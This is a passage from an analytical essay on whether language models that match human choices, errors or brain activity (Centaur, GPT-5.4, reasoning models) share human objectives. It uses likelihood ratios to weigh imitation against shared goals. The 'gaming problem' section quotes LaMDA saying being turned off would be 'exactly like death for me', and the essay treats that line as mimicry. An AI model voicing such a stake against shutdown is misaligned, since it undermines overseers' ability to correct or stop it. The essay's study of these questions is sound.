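Several of these problems have been in textbooks for decades, so memorized results could explain part of the match. Memorization is less likely to explain the effect of a demanding conversation that the researchers designed themselves. GPT-5's weaker result is consistent with newer post-training moving models away from human behavior, but the two model families differ in too many ways to be sure.

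### Predicting a survey before its publication

Researchers can prevent a model from copying a result by testing the model before the result is published. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues wrote 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. In 2025 they showed pairs of stories to a broad sample of Americans and asked each person which life they would prefer for themselves. Before publishing the survey's results, they gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a human respondent.

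GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a random person's at 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned first. The choices of two people who saw the same pair correlated at 0.22. The model could match a person's choices better than a second person did because its answers were less noisy and tended to follow the majority. Allowing for noise in both the model's and people's choices, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

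The model's trade-offs were also fairly close to people's. When it answered directly, its choices implied a value of longer life relative to income about 45% higher than people's, and a value of avoiding hardship at work about 31% lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it predicted individual choices better, but the implied value of longer life was more than twice that of people.

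The timing rules out GPT-5.4 having memorized this survey's answers or its estimates, but not imitation more broadly. Obituaries, novels and online discussions of career regrets contain a lot about which lives people envy, and Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that the model learned from such writing. Economists had also published other estimates of what people will pay for a longer life. Training on any of this could let a model predict the results of a new survey.

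However, GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the spread of human answers. Two people agreed on a pair 61% of the time, so a model that sampled its answers from the human distribution would repeat its own choice 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice about 92% of the time. When it answered directly, it also favored whichever story came second, whereas people slightly favored the first. A model that copied the human choice statistics perfectly would show neither difference, but post-training could have turned a majority preference learned from text into a nearly fixed answer.

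The study does not establish whether GPT-5.4 wants any of the things it chose. Abdel Haq and colleagues claim only that its answers carry information about human preferences, whether or not it understands them. The model was also answering as a human respondent, about income and years of life that it could not have.

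## Centaur, a model fitted to human choices, and its match with brain activity

Records of human choices make up a small and unknown part of an ordinary language model's training text. With Centaur, researchers know which choices its developers added and how much those choices changed its predictions. The developers also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of people playing a game in which it can predict their choices. Several groups have since tried to find out what its predictions depend on.

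### Ten million choices written out as text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each document records one person's complete session, including the instructions, what the person saw, every response and any feedback. In one sample, the participant chooses 3 points for certain over an 0.8 probability of 4 points, a scaled-down version of Kahneman and Tversky's lottery.

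They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the responses. They left its original weights alone and added small trainable matrices called low-rank adapters. Where a layer used to turn an input X into XW, it now produces

XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α is a fixed scale, and training changes only L₁ and L₂. The adapters together are 0.15% of the size of the original model. The model reads the whole transcript, but only the human responses count towards the loss. This is behavioral cloning, in which the situation is the transcript up to each response.

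Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. For these participants, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for a collection of cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks. This means that Centaur gave the response a person actually made a probability of about 64% on average (geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

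Binz and colleagues also tested three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as reasoning and following instructions. None predicted people's choices better than plain Llama. Centaur's improvement therefore came from the human choices it was trained on, not from extra training as such.

Centaur had an advantage over the cognitive models in this comparison. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could infer from a participant's earlier responses that she was, for example, unusually cautious. When Binz and colleagues withheld the earlier responses in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later payments, Centaur only matched the cognitive models.

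### The two-step task

Much of the argument about Centaur concerns one experiment, the two-step task. In its usual version, the player is looking for treasure in space and first picks one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, and ship B does the reverse. On the planet, she picks one of two aliens, who gives her either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

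Suppose she takes ship A, lands on the blue planet against the odds, and gets treasure there. A *model-free* player repeats whatever came before a reward, so she takes ship A again. A *model-based* player works out where each ship is likely to go. If the best alien on the blue planet now seems to have treasure 70% of the time, and the best one on the red planet 50%, the two ships are worth

ship A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

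ship B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

so she switches to ship B. Both players want treasure, but they leave different choice statistics, and psychologists use the difference to estimate how much someone plans.

Binz and colleagues had Centaur play this game by itself, adding each of its responses to the transcript before the next one. Some runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based, and others were mixtures, in much the same proportions as among people. Centaur had learned both the average and the spread of human strategies, as expected of a model that imitates human choices well.

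### Tests on new material

The strongest replies to the objection that Centaur merely fits its training data come from experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, with experiments from Psych-101 in the first row.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
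| Repeated choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Psych-101 included repeated choices between two options and among more than three, but none among exactly three. Binz and colleagues deliberately left out all studies of logical reasoning. They also checked Psych-101 for signs that Llama had memorized the experiments during its original training, and found none.

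Memorized answers can't produce these results. But the magic carpets change only the story, so it is less clear how new the material was. In the task with three options, the cognitive model had to use parameters fitted to a game with two. Its score of 0.98 is not far from the 1.10 expected for random guessing, so Llama is the fairer comparison. Binz and colleagues also tried six other kinds of experiment. Centaur's lead over Llama was statistically significant in five of them, but not in the sixth, a task with long sequences of decisions.

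Smaller models trained in the same way transfer less well. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter Centaur on familiar experiments. All 14 models beat the study's best base model on those experiments, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. That base model was one of the largest in the study, which puts the small ones at a disadvantage in this comparison. Training on human choices seems to have taught the small models mostly about particular kinds of experiment.

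Letting Centaur run freely is a harder test than having it predict one response at a time, because its mistakes can build up. In a game with two slot machines, it won an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and it tried the less familiar machine about as often as they did. A model with the copycat problem, which always repeats the last action, could not have done this.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur stand in for participants who guessed how another player would act in four economic games. It guessed correctly 64% of the time for human players and 35% of the time for artificial players with matched statistics. People in the original experiment showed the same gap. Centaur evidently does more than spot patterns in any sequence. But a system trying to guess correctly would also have benefited from learning the artificial players' habits, so the gap is a sign that Centaur resembles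 people rather than that it was trying to guess correctly.

### What the predictions rest on

In 2025 two groups argued that Centaur makes too little use of the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur could beat the cognitive models on some tasks even when the prompt contained no psychological task, and it did worse than them on others when the earlier choices were removed. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

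*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur with three altered prompts on the four tasks where it fitted people best. One prompt left out the instructions, another left out everything except the choices, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to "always output the character J" wherever the transcript called for a response. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices.

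Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, but they also report that it predicted people significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the three altered conditions, so it was not ignoring the text. The misleading instruction to press J every time is also a doubtful test of understanding. Centaur's developers trained it to predict transcripts, not to obey them, and if a participant has kept pressing other keys despite the instruction, it is sensible to predict that she will continue to do so. The result does count against the idea that Centaur tries to do the task as described, because a player who was trying would have pressed J.

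Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* misreported this experiment. It gave the instruction as "Please choose option A" and said that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, although many such experiments have no correct answer. Centaur's developers had not replied to the outlet's questions before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither paper, told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and had not refuted the wider program, but had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

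Oh and Gobet supply the best evidence on Centaur's side. They removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived. With k possible responses, guessing scores ln k, so the surviving share is

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − score before removal)

For example, if a model's loss on a choice between two responses rises from 0.44 to 0.48, the model keeps (0.693 − 0.48)/(0.693 − 0.44) = 84% of its advantage over chance. The results below are averages over eight models.

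| What the models could read | Share of advantage kept |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Earlier choices, with vague placeholders such as "a shape" for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Earlier choices and the list of permitted responses | −26% |

A negative share means that the model did worse than guessing. The models did only slightly worse without instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they depended heavily on what people saw and what they won. Oh and Gobet note that their 27 tasks include the two sequential tasks on which Xie and Zhu had found that choice history was enough, but that this finding does not hold on average across the 27.

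Scores below guessing suggest that the altered transcripts confused the models. A network that has always read "a small white triangle" may make confident but wrong predictions when it reads "a shape". The experiment therefore shows what these models use, not how well a model trained only on earlier choices could predict people. Oh and Gobet also ran it on their own smaller models, and Centaur's results may differ.

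Oh and Gobet then shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the questions carries no information. Shuffling barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, people choose between money now and money later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in that experiment. Oh and Gobet accept that their models exploit statistical regularities, but say these regularities reflect how the tasks work.

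That verdict seems fair for the small models, and probably for much of what Centaur does. But the dispute over shortcuts is about which information Centaur uses to predict a choice, which doesn't settle what its objective is. People respond to payoffs, so any model that predicts people well has to use information about payoffs, whether or not its objective is to obtain them. A model trained to imitate treasure hunters, for example, would use information about treasure.

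### A model of behavior without a theory

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but question what it explains. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that its developers did not put it through severe tests. They also argue that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment make it behave in ways no person would. They add that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists nothing about why people behave as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behavior without cognition, and points out that the same method could fit data from any domain, including data that no human produced.

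In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo and colleagues set out to show that models without Centaur's training can match people about as well as Centaur does. They gave five general-purpose models a description of the two-step task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58. Centaur's published score on the magic-carpet version was 0.51.

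These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons that Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. First, the models could look up whether each alien would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no player can know. When that information was withheld, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Second, the team had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly. Still, the comparison suggests that a model given the treasure's location can score well on this task without any training on human choices.

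They also scored Centaur against four requirements for playing the two-step task as people do, and found that it met only one, keeping earlier events available. It failed on memory limits because it can look back over the whole session, while people hold three or four items in mind. They judged that it failed on learning because its weights stay fixed while it plays. This judgment is premature, because a network can keep a running estimate of each alien in its activity as it reads, without changing its weights. Only examining Centaur's internal activity would settle whether it does this.

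Another limit, which Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Centaur*, is that Psych-101 never follows the same person from one experiment to another. Someone who hates losing money presumably hates it in both a slot-machine task and a lottery task, but Psych-101 gives a model no data linking one person's choices across the two. Asano and colleagues collected 261,551 decisions by 591 people who each did several of 12 tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

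It predicted choices between slot machines from behavior in quite different tasks with a score of 0.787, against 0.828 for Centaur (lower is better). On tasks that involve weighing risk, reward and delay, also predicted from other kinds of task, Centaur scored 0.802, worse than the 0.735 Qwen3-14B scored without any training on choices. Training on one collection of human choices can evidently make a model worse at predicting others. The model that Asano and colleagues trained also encoded each participant's tendencies in its internal activity, which brings it closer to representing what a particular person wants, though not to having those wants itself.

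### Predicting brain activity from Centaur

Binz and colleagues claim that training on human choices alone made Centaur's internal activity more like human brain activity. They used functional MRI scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. Some had played the magic-carpet version and others an abstract version, neither of which appears in Psych-101.

Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the text of each session and recorded its internal activity before each choice and after each result. They reduced this activity to the combinations of units that together held 95% of its variance. For each participant and brain region, they fitted a linear map from these combinations to brain activity on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third. They then averaged the correlations over all regions.

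Centaur's best layer predicted the brain scans with a correlation of about 0.37. Centaur did better than Llama at every layer compared, better than an untrained network of the same design, and far better than the internal quantities of a cognitive model.

The gap between Centaur and the cognitive model is weak evidence about which is more like the brain, because a cognitive model of this task tracks a handful of values, while Centaur gives the regression many features. Binz and colleagues say the analysis was possible only because Centaur's representations are expressive. Comparing Centaur with Llama is more informative, since Llama has the same design and lacks only the training on choices.

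A second test used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that fine-tuning had not degraded the model. Centaur's correlation with brain activity was 0.007 higher than Llama's, a difference that was barely significant with all layers combined and not significant in any single layer. Training on choices thus clearly improved predictions of brain activity while people were making choices, but hardly improved them while people were reading.

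### Why the brain match follows from the choices

To predict which spaceship a player will take next, a model has to track which one she took last, where it went, which alien she picked and whether she got treasure. Her brain tracks the same things. Her visual cortex responds to the screen, her motor cortex moves the finger that presses the key, and regions deep in the brain respond when a reward is better or worse than she expected. All of this activity follows the events of the game, which are listed in the transcript given to Centaur.

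The fitted map then only has to put weight on the part of Centaur's activity that records an event. Suppose a region responds more to treasure than to junk, and this difference accounts for 10% of the variation in its signal. Any predictor containing a 1 for treasure and a 0 for junk, even a spreadsheet column, can then reach a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32.

Llama receives the same transcript, so its activity contains these facts too, but training on choices favors a network that represents them prominently. If the last result helps to predict the next response, carrying that result clearly from layer to layer lowers the loss. The compression step keeps the directions in which activity varies most, and regularization discourages the large weights that features with little variation would need, so both steps favor a network in which the relevant facts are prominent. Fine-tuning on choices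 could therefore improve the match with the brain even if it did not give Centaur the goal of obtaining treasure.

The detailed results fit this account. Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this. Centaur also did better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens, a small region whose activity follows unexpected rewards. Activity there is closer to what people mean by wanting something, but it responds to outcomes stated in the transcript and to expectations that anyone could estimate from earlier outcomes.

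Centaur's good prediction of choices and its good prediction of brain activity are therefore not independent findings. Knowing only that Centaur predicts choices well, we would expect it to predict activity in the motor cortex, and probably the accumbens, whether it only imitates the players' choices or shares their aims.

A stricter analysis would first subtract from the scans everything that the choices, the rewards and the stage of the trial can predict, then test whether Centaur predicts the rest. If it did, Centaur might also share a computation with the brain, such as a way of estimating how good each alien is, but this would not show that they share an objective.

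Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that a high correlation with brain data is easy to get. They prompted general-purpose models to predict how strongly 14 brain regions would respond for each decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions correlated with the human scans at 0.93, compared with 0.37 for Centaur.

However, the two figures measure different things. Centaur's concerns changes in one region's activity over a session, while Gemini's concerns differences between regions at a single moment. Gemini's instructions also included an example of a typical pattern. If the visual areas always respond most in this task, a model that repeats the same 14 numbers every time will score well without predicting any change. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the result as a replication. The problem is a good reason to check what any reported correlation was calculated across.

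### Hidden causes in other brain scores

Similar problems affect comparisons between brains and models not fitted to choices. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes language models trained only on written text that predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Because longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, the fitted map could link the number of letters, reflected in the models' activity, to the number of sounds, which the auditory cortex followed. When Toneva's group located and disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

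Toneva adds that they caught this only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Matches in the regions involved in valuing and deciding are harder to check, and a false one would be easier to mistake for a shared motive.

Time can also confound the comparison. Scanner signals drift slowly, so two measurements taken seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is thinking. If researchers test a model on moments scattered among those they used for fitting, a feature that tracks little more than time can score well. Binz and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing on a separate block of scanning.

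A 2026 experiment with video games separated success at a task from the match with brain activity. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* (Lynn, 2026) summarizes this work by Botos Csaba, Sreejan Kumar, Momchil Tomov and colleagues. They scanned 32 people as they worked out the rules of simple, unfamiliar games, and gave text descriptions of the same games to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. The best models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, needed about as many steps as people to win for the first time.

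The reasoning models' internal activity predicted the scans with a correlation of about 0.06, while agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, stayed below 0.01. This gap may reflect how much information each system represents more than what it is trying to do. The agents had trained on other games and kept only a compact summary of the board, while the reasoning models had a full written history. If brain predictivity measured shared aims, it would be odd for the agents trained to collect rewards to do worst.

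The researchers then stopped the reasoning models from writing out their thoughts. According to Lynn, the share of games they solved fell sharply, but the activity of a version of Qwen3.5, the model that had predicted the brain scans best, still predicted them nearly as well. Shuffling the order of its activity within a level also made little difference. The match therefore seems to come from how the model represents the current screen, not from its plans.

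### Training on the brain itself

None of these models was trained on brain scans, so the scans have so far served only as a test. This is beginning to change with brain-tuning, in which Toneva's group further trains language models on brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching films. The tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and their predictions rely on more than word length.

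Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and proposes training general-purpose models on brain data. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, treats behavior as a projection of brain activity. On this view, text and choices preserve only part of human thinking, and brain scans could supply some of the rest, including signals of how people value things. One proposed method, reinforcement learning from human brain, is meant for tasks where developers now rely on people's ratings.

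Brain data might well reveal more about people's objectives than their choices do. Brain scans would presumably differ between a gambler who hopes to lose and one who hopes to win, and a model trained on the scans could learn to tell the two apart.

Brain predictivity would be even weaker evidence about a model's own objectives if developers trained the model on brain recordings. Suppose they train it to reproduce the response of the nucleus accumbens when people find treasure. Its activity will rise when treasure appears in the text, and it will match accumbens activity in people whose data were not used in training, much as Centaur matches the choices of new participants. The match would exist because the developers trained for it, using brain recordings instead of records of choices.

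## How much a behavioral match counts as evidence

Researchers have found many matches between models and people in choices, mistakes and brain activity. A match is weaker evidence that a model shares the human objective if the match was likely anyway. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of the match if the model shares the human objective, divided by the probability if it doesn't.

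### One match in numbers

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that a model shares the objective behind people's choices on some task, and an 80% chance that it only imitates them. The odds of a shared objective are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a match:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

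A model that shares people's objective might match their choices with probability 0.9, since it could still make more mistakes than they do or choose more rationally. A model that only imitates human choices might match them with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.85 = 1.06, so a match raises the odds of a shared objective from 0.25 to 0.265, or from a probability of 20% to 21%.

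Now suppose the system has never trained on human data and, without a shared objective, would match people only by chance, with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 9, the new odds are 2.25, and belief in a shared objective rises to 69%, even if the system made exactly the same choices as the imitator.

The table varies the probability of a match without a shared objective and keeps the other two figures fixed.

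| Probability of a match without a shared objective | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% |

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, makes the same argument about consciousness. Training on human text makes a model more likely to talk about feelings as a person would, even if it feels nothing, and optimizing it for conversation and human approval can make such talk more likely still. Its statements about feelings can therefore become more persuasive while becoming weaker evidence that it has them. Similarly, as developers get better at making models imitate human choices, matches become more common and each one provides less evidence.

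In the last row, a match slightly lowers the belief that the system shares people's objective, because an imitator matches people more reliably than a system with that objective would. In chess, for example, Leela, which was trained to win, matched 46.0% of moves by players rated 1900, while Maia, which was trained to copy human moves, matched 52.9%. If we had to guess which of the two was playing, each matched move would favor Maia, multiplying the odds that it was Leela by 0.46/0.529 = 0.87.

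A failed match can change belief more than a successful one. If the model in the first example failed to match people, the ratio would be 0.1/0.15 = 0.67 and belief would fall to 14%, a bigger change than a success would produce. Centaur's departure from human behavior in the potion-brewing game may therefore be stronger evidence than another success on set questions would be.

A behavioral match with a likelihood ratio close to 1 should barely change someone's belief that a model shares human objectives. Someone who began at 60%, perhaps because the developers had rewarded the model for winning money, would end at 61%. The imitation confound removes one reason for thinking that the model shares human objectives, but we would need other evidence to conclude that it doesn't.

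### Ten matches from one training set

Ten independent matches with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would multiply the odds by about 1.8 and raise belief from 20% to only about 31%. Passing 50% would take 25 such matches.

Even that overstates the evidence, because the matches are unlikely to be independent among models that only imitate people. Such a model learned how people treat risk, delay and fairness from the same body of text, so one that copies people well on nine tasks will probably copy them well on the tenth.

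In the extreme case, training produces either a good copy that matches people on every task, with probability 0.85, or a poor copy that matches them on none. Suppose a model with the human objective also matches people on every task, with probability 0.9, or on none. Ten matches then give the same likelihood ratio as one match, 1.06, and the probability that the model has the human objective stays at 21%. Real cases presumably lie between 21% and 31%.

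*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes precautions for AI systems that might be conscious, and relies partly on combining several kinds of evidence. It argues that mimicry on one of the five dimensions it considers doesn't automatically produce a coherent picture across all of them, and that clusters of markers from independent sources are still useful evidence even if a system can fake any one marker.

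Agreement across several sources adds evidence only if the sources are independent. Human writing already contains the whole cluster of related behaviors, since people who dread losses at the casino also write about insurance and savings, so a model that imitates them well will look coherent too. Testing a second company's model adds little if both companies trained on much the same internet text. Brain data have the same problem, since much of Centaur's match with the motor cortex follows from how well it predicts choices.

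### Which matches count for more

A match in average choice rates on familiar tasks is the weakest evidence. Training on human choices pushes a model towards these rates, and a weighted coin could reproduce any one of them.

Textbook biases are slightly stronger evidence. The certainty effect is a relation between answers to two different questions, so a weighted coin wouldn't show it. But textbooks print the result, and a model could have learned it from them. A bias also has more to do with how people weigh their options than with what they want. A system could want money as much as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did and show no certainty effect.

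Matches in trial-by-trial errors rank next as evidence, because published summaries rarely record which person erred on which trial. A model trained only on such summaries that still made the same mistakes as people on the same trials would probably share some of their limitations. This advantage disappears for Maia and Centaur, because their developers trained them on individual moves and responses. Agreement on the trials where a person switches is also more informative than average agreement.

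Matching differences between individuals is harder for a model that has learned only a crowd's average choices. To predict that one participant will gamble where another won't, a model has to infer something about each of them, perhaps including what they want. Accurate predictions of this kind are fairly good evidence that the model represents people's objectives. But a model that can match both a cautious saver and a reckless gambler is unlikely to share both their objectives at once. Consistent caution about losses in lotteries, slot machines and negotiations, whatever role the prompt gave the model, would be better evidence that it has objectives of its own.

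Matching choices in situations absent from the training data are stronger evidence still, because the human record doesn't determine what an imitator will do there. If the chance of a match through imitation falls to 0.4, the ratio is 2.25 and belief rises from 20% to 36%. But it is hard to know what was absent. The survey about life stories was not in GPT-5.4's training data, but that data probably included plenty of text about which lives people envy. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained is a clearer case, because it used a causal link that no demonstrator had used.

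*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, suggests several ways to rescue behavioral tests of consciousness that would also help here. These include filtering the relevant material out of training data, using held-out datasets, and developing methods for determining from a model's internal workings whether mimicry produced a given behavior. Filtering seems practical for a single bias or one kind of gamble, but much less so for human preferences in general, which show in almost everything people write. The reply also suggests questioning many variants of one model, on the grounds that consistent answers are more credible. This would help less with objectives, because variants that learned from the same text could all have copied the same preference.

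A behavioral match is the strongest evidence when the system was trained without any human data, because imitation can't explain it. Even then, the match doesn't necessarily mean that the system and humans share an objective.

### Dopamine and a shared learning rule

Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Reinforcement-learning programs learn from the same quantity, the difference between the reward r and the expected reward V. In the simplest version, the program moves V a small step towards each new reward, and V settles near the average reward.

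Computer scientists later developed distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns about the whole range of possible rewards as well as their average. One way to do this is to keep many expectations and have each react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a signal leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. An expectation that moves up at rate α⁺ after a good surprise and down at rate α⁻ after a bad one settles where the two movements balance:

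α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal rates, V is 5. If good surprises count three times as much as bad ones, V is 7.5, and if bad ones count three times as much, it is 2.5. A reward of 6 drops is a bad surprise relative to the optimistic expectation of 7.5 and a good surprise relative to the pessimistic expectation of 2.5.

In 2020 Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that received rewards of varying size. The neurons differed in how large a reward it took to raise their firing above its usual level. Neurons that needed a larger reward also tended to respond more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, as the theory predicts. The researchers could use the neurons' activity to partly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received.

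Nobody had trained the programs to reproduce the activity of mouse neurons, so copying is a poor explanation for the match, though reinforcement learning did borrow ideas from earlier research on animal learning. The match is good evidence that brains and programs can share a learning rule, but the rule takes reward as an input and works with any reward. The mice were learning about something to drink, a program that plays Atari games learns about points, and a program rewarded for losing could use the same rule.

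Arithmetic-GPT also predicted human choices without human choice data or any stake in money, which makes the figure of 0.1 for a chance match look too low. Suppose a system without the human objective has an even chance of sharing the relevant computation, and that it matches people with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of a match without a shared objective is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. One match now raises belief in a shared objective from 20% to 31% instead of 69%, about the same increase as ten independent matches from an imitator.

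### The gaming problem

Philosophers have had a similar debate about whether AI systems can feel. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with the company's language model LaMDA. When asked whether being turned off would be something like death, the model produced the reply, "It would be exactly like death for me." Lemoine took such replies as a sign that LaMDA had feelings.

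In a 2023 essay on YFile, York University's news site, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argue that words like these are evidence of feelings in a person but not in a system trained on huge amounts of human writing. They call this the *gaming problem*. A system without feelings can use human-generated data to mimic the behavior that persuades people it has them, even without intending to deceive.

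The same problem arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press on it too hard. The robot only has to register the pressure and convert it into an expression modeled on a typical human response. Its grimace therefore indicates only pressure, even though a grimace is a good sign of pain in a human patient.

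Andrews and Birch contrast this with research on animals. Scientists look for pain in octopuses and crabs by checking whether an animal tends its wounds, gives up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once the stimulus is severe enough, or comes to prefer a place where it received pain relief. An octopus can't have learned these behaviors from descriptions of what people find convincing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that behavior never fully settles whether any system is conscious, but that language models present an extra problem because they are trained to imitate creatures that do feel pain.

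The octopus belongs near the top of the table and the language model near the bottom. Andrews and Birch conclude that a marker loses its evidential value once a system can game it. The calculation supports a milder conclusion, that the value shrinks as successful mimicry becomes more likely and disappears only when a system without feelings would show the marker as often as one with them.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) reach a similar position in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets us, they think we should assume it is conscious, because it would be strange luck if humans were among the few sophisticated creatures that are. They don't think we should assume the same about a robot that greets us in the same way but was designed to mimic people. They recommend skepticism or uncertainty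 about the robot rather than denial, which is also what a ratio near 1 supports.

The parallel with objectives is imperfect, and the differences make objectives easier to study. Schwitzgebel and Pober describe complex goal-seeking as a pattern of behavior that doesn't presuppose consciousness, so a robot could have objectives without feeling anything. Experimenters can also test for an objective, for instance by making the outcome worthless and checking whether the behavior changes, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

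### When "it only imitates" becomes an excuse

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro warns that talk of imitation can become a way to dismiss any evidence. Someone who has already decided that a system can't be intelligent calls its behavior mimicry, even when the same behavior would count as intelligent in a person. Gilestro finds the same pattern in the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. Eighteen prominent men examined her and attested that she had written it, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that the comparison is between the forms of reasoning, not the wrongs involved.

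Gilestro asks skeptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The criterion must be measurable, and meeting it must also count as evidence for a human or an animal. This challenge applies to claims about objectives as much as to claims about intelligence. Someone who calls every human-like choice imitation, however a model behaves when the outcomes change, fails the challenge because no behavior would count against their claim. The imitation explanation can be tested, however, because it predicts that a model's choices will follow the recorded human choices even where these no longer produce the outcome people wanted.

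Gilestro also objects to dismissing everything a model does because it learned from people. That reasoning would dismiss what people do too, since they learn from one another. Checking whether a model has seen the test questions is still good practice. The same objection applies to objectives. A woman who learned to like olives from her parents really does like them, and a model could also acquire an objective from human text. But we have other evidence that the woman likes olives, such as her buying them when nobody is watching. Learning from human text doesn't rule out the model having an objective, but it makes the behavioral match a poor reason for inferring one.

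Gilestro's evidence bears more on capability than on objectives. Gilestro cites networks that learned to represent the state of an Othello board from lists of moves alone, and systems that produce new mathematical proofs. These are good reasons to reject the idea that models merely repeat surface patterns. But a system can be highly intelligent without sharing any human goals, and a more capable system is also a better imitator, which weakens the evidence from a behavioral match. Gilestro limits the argument to intelligence and accepts that a base model has no goals of its own, but regards systems with tools, memory and planning as closer to pursuing goals.

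In one of Gilestro's thought experiments, a language model arrives as a black box on an extraterrestrial probe. Gilestro suspects many people would be readier to call it intelligent than an identical model whose construction they knew about. Gilestro accepts that construction history is evidence but asks how much weight it should get. It should get a lot when we infer a model's objectives. If the box shared people's preference for a sure 3,000, the match would be astonishing, because we'd have no reason to think the model had been exposed to human choices. If we then found the whole internet in its training data, the match should no longer surprise us.

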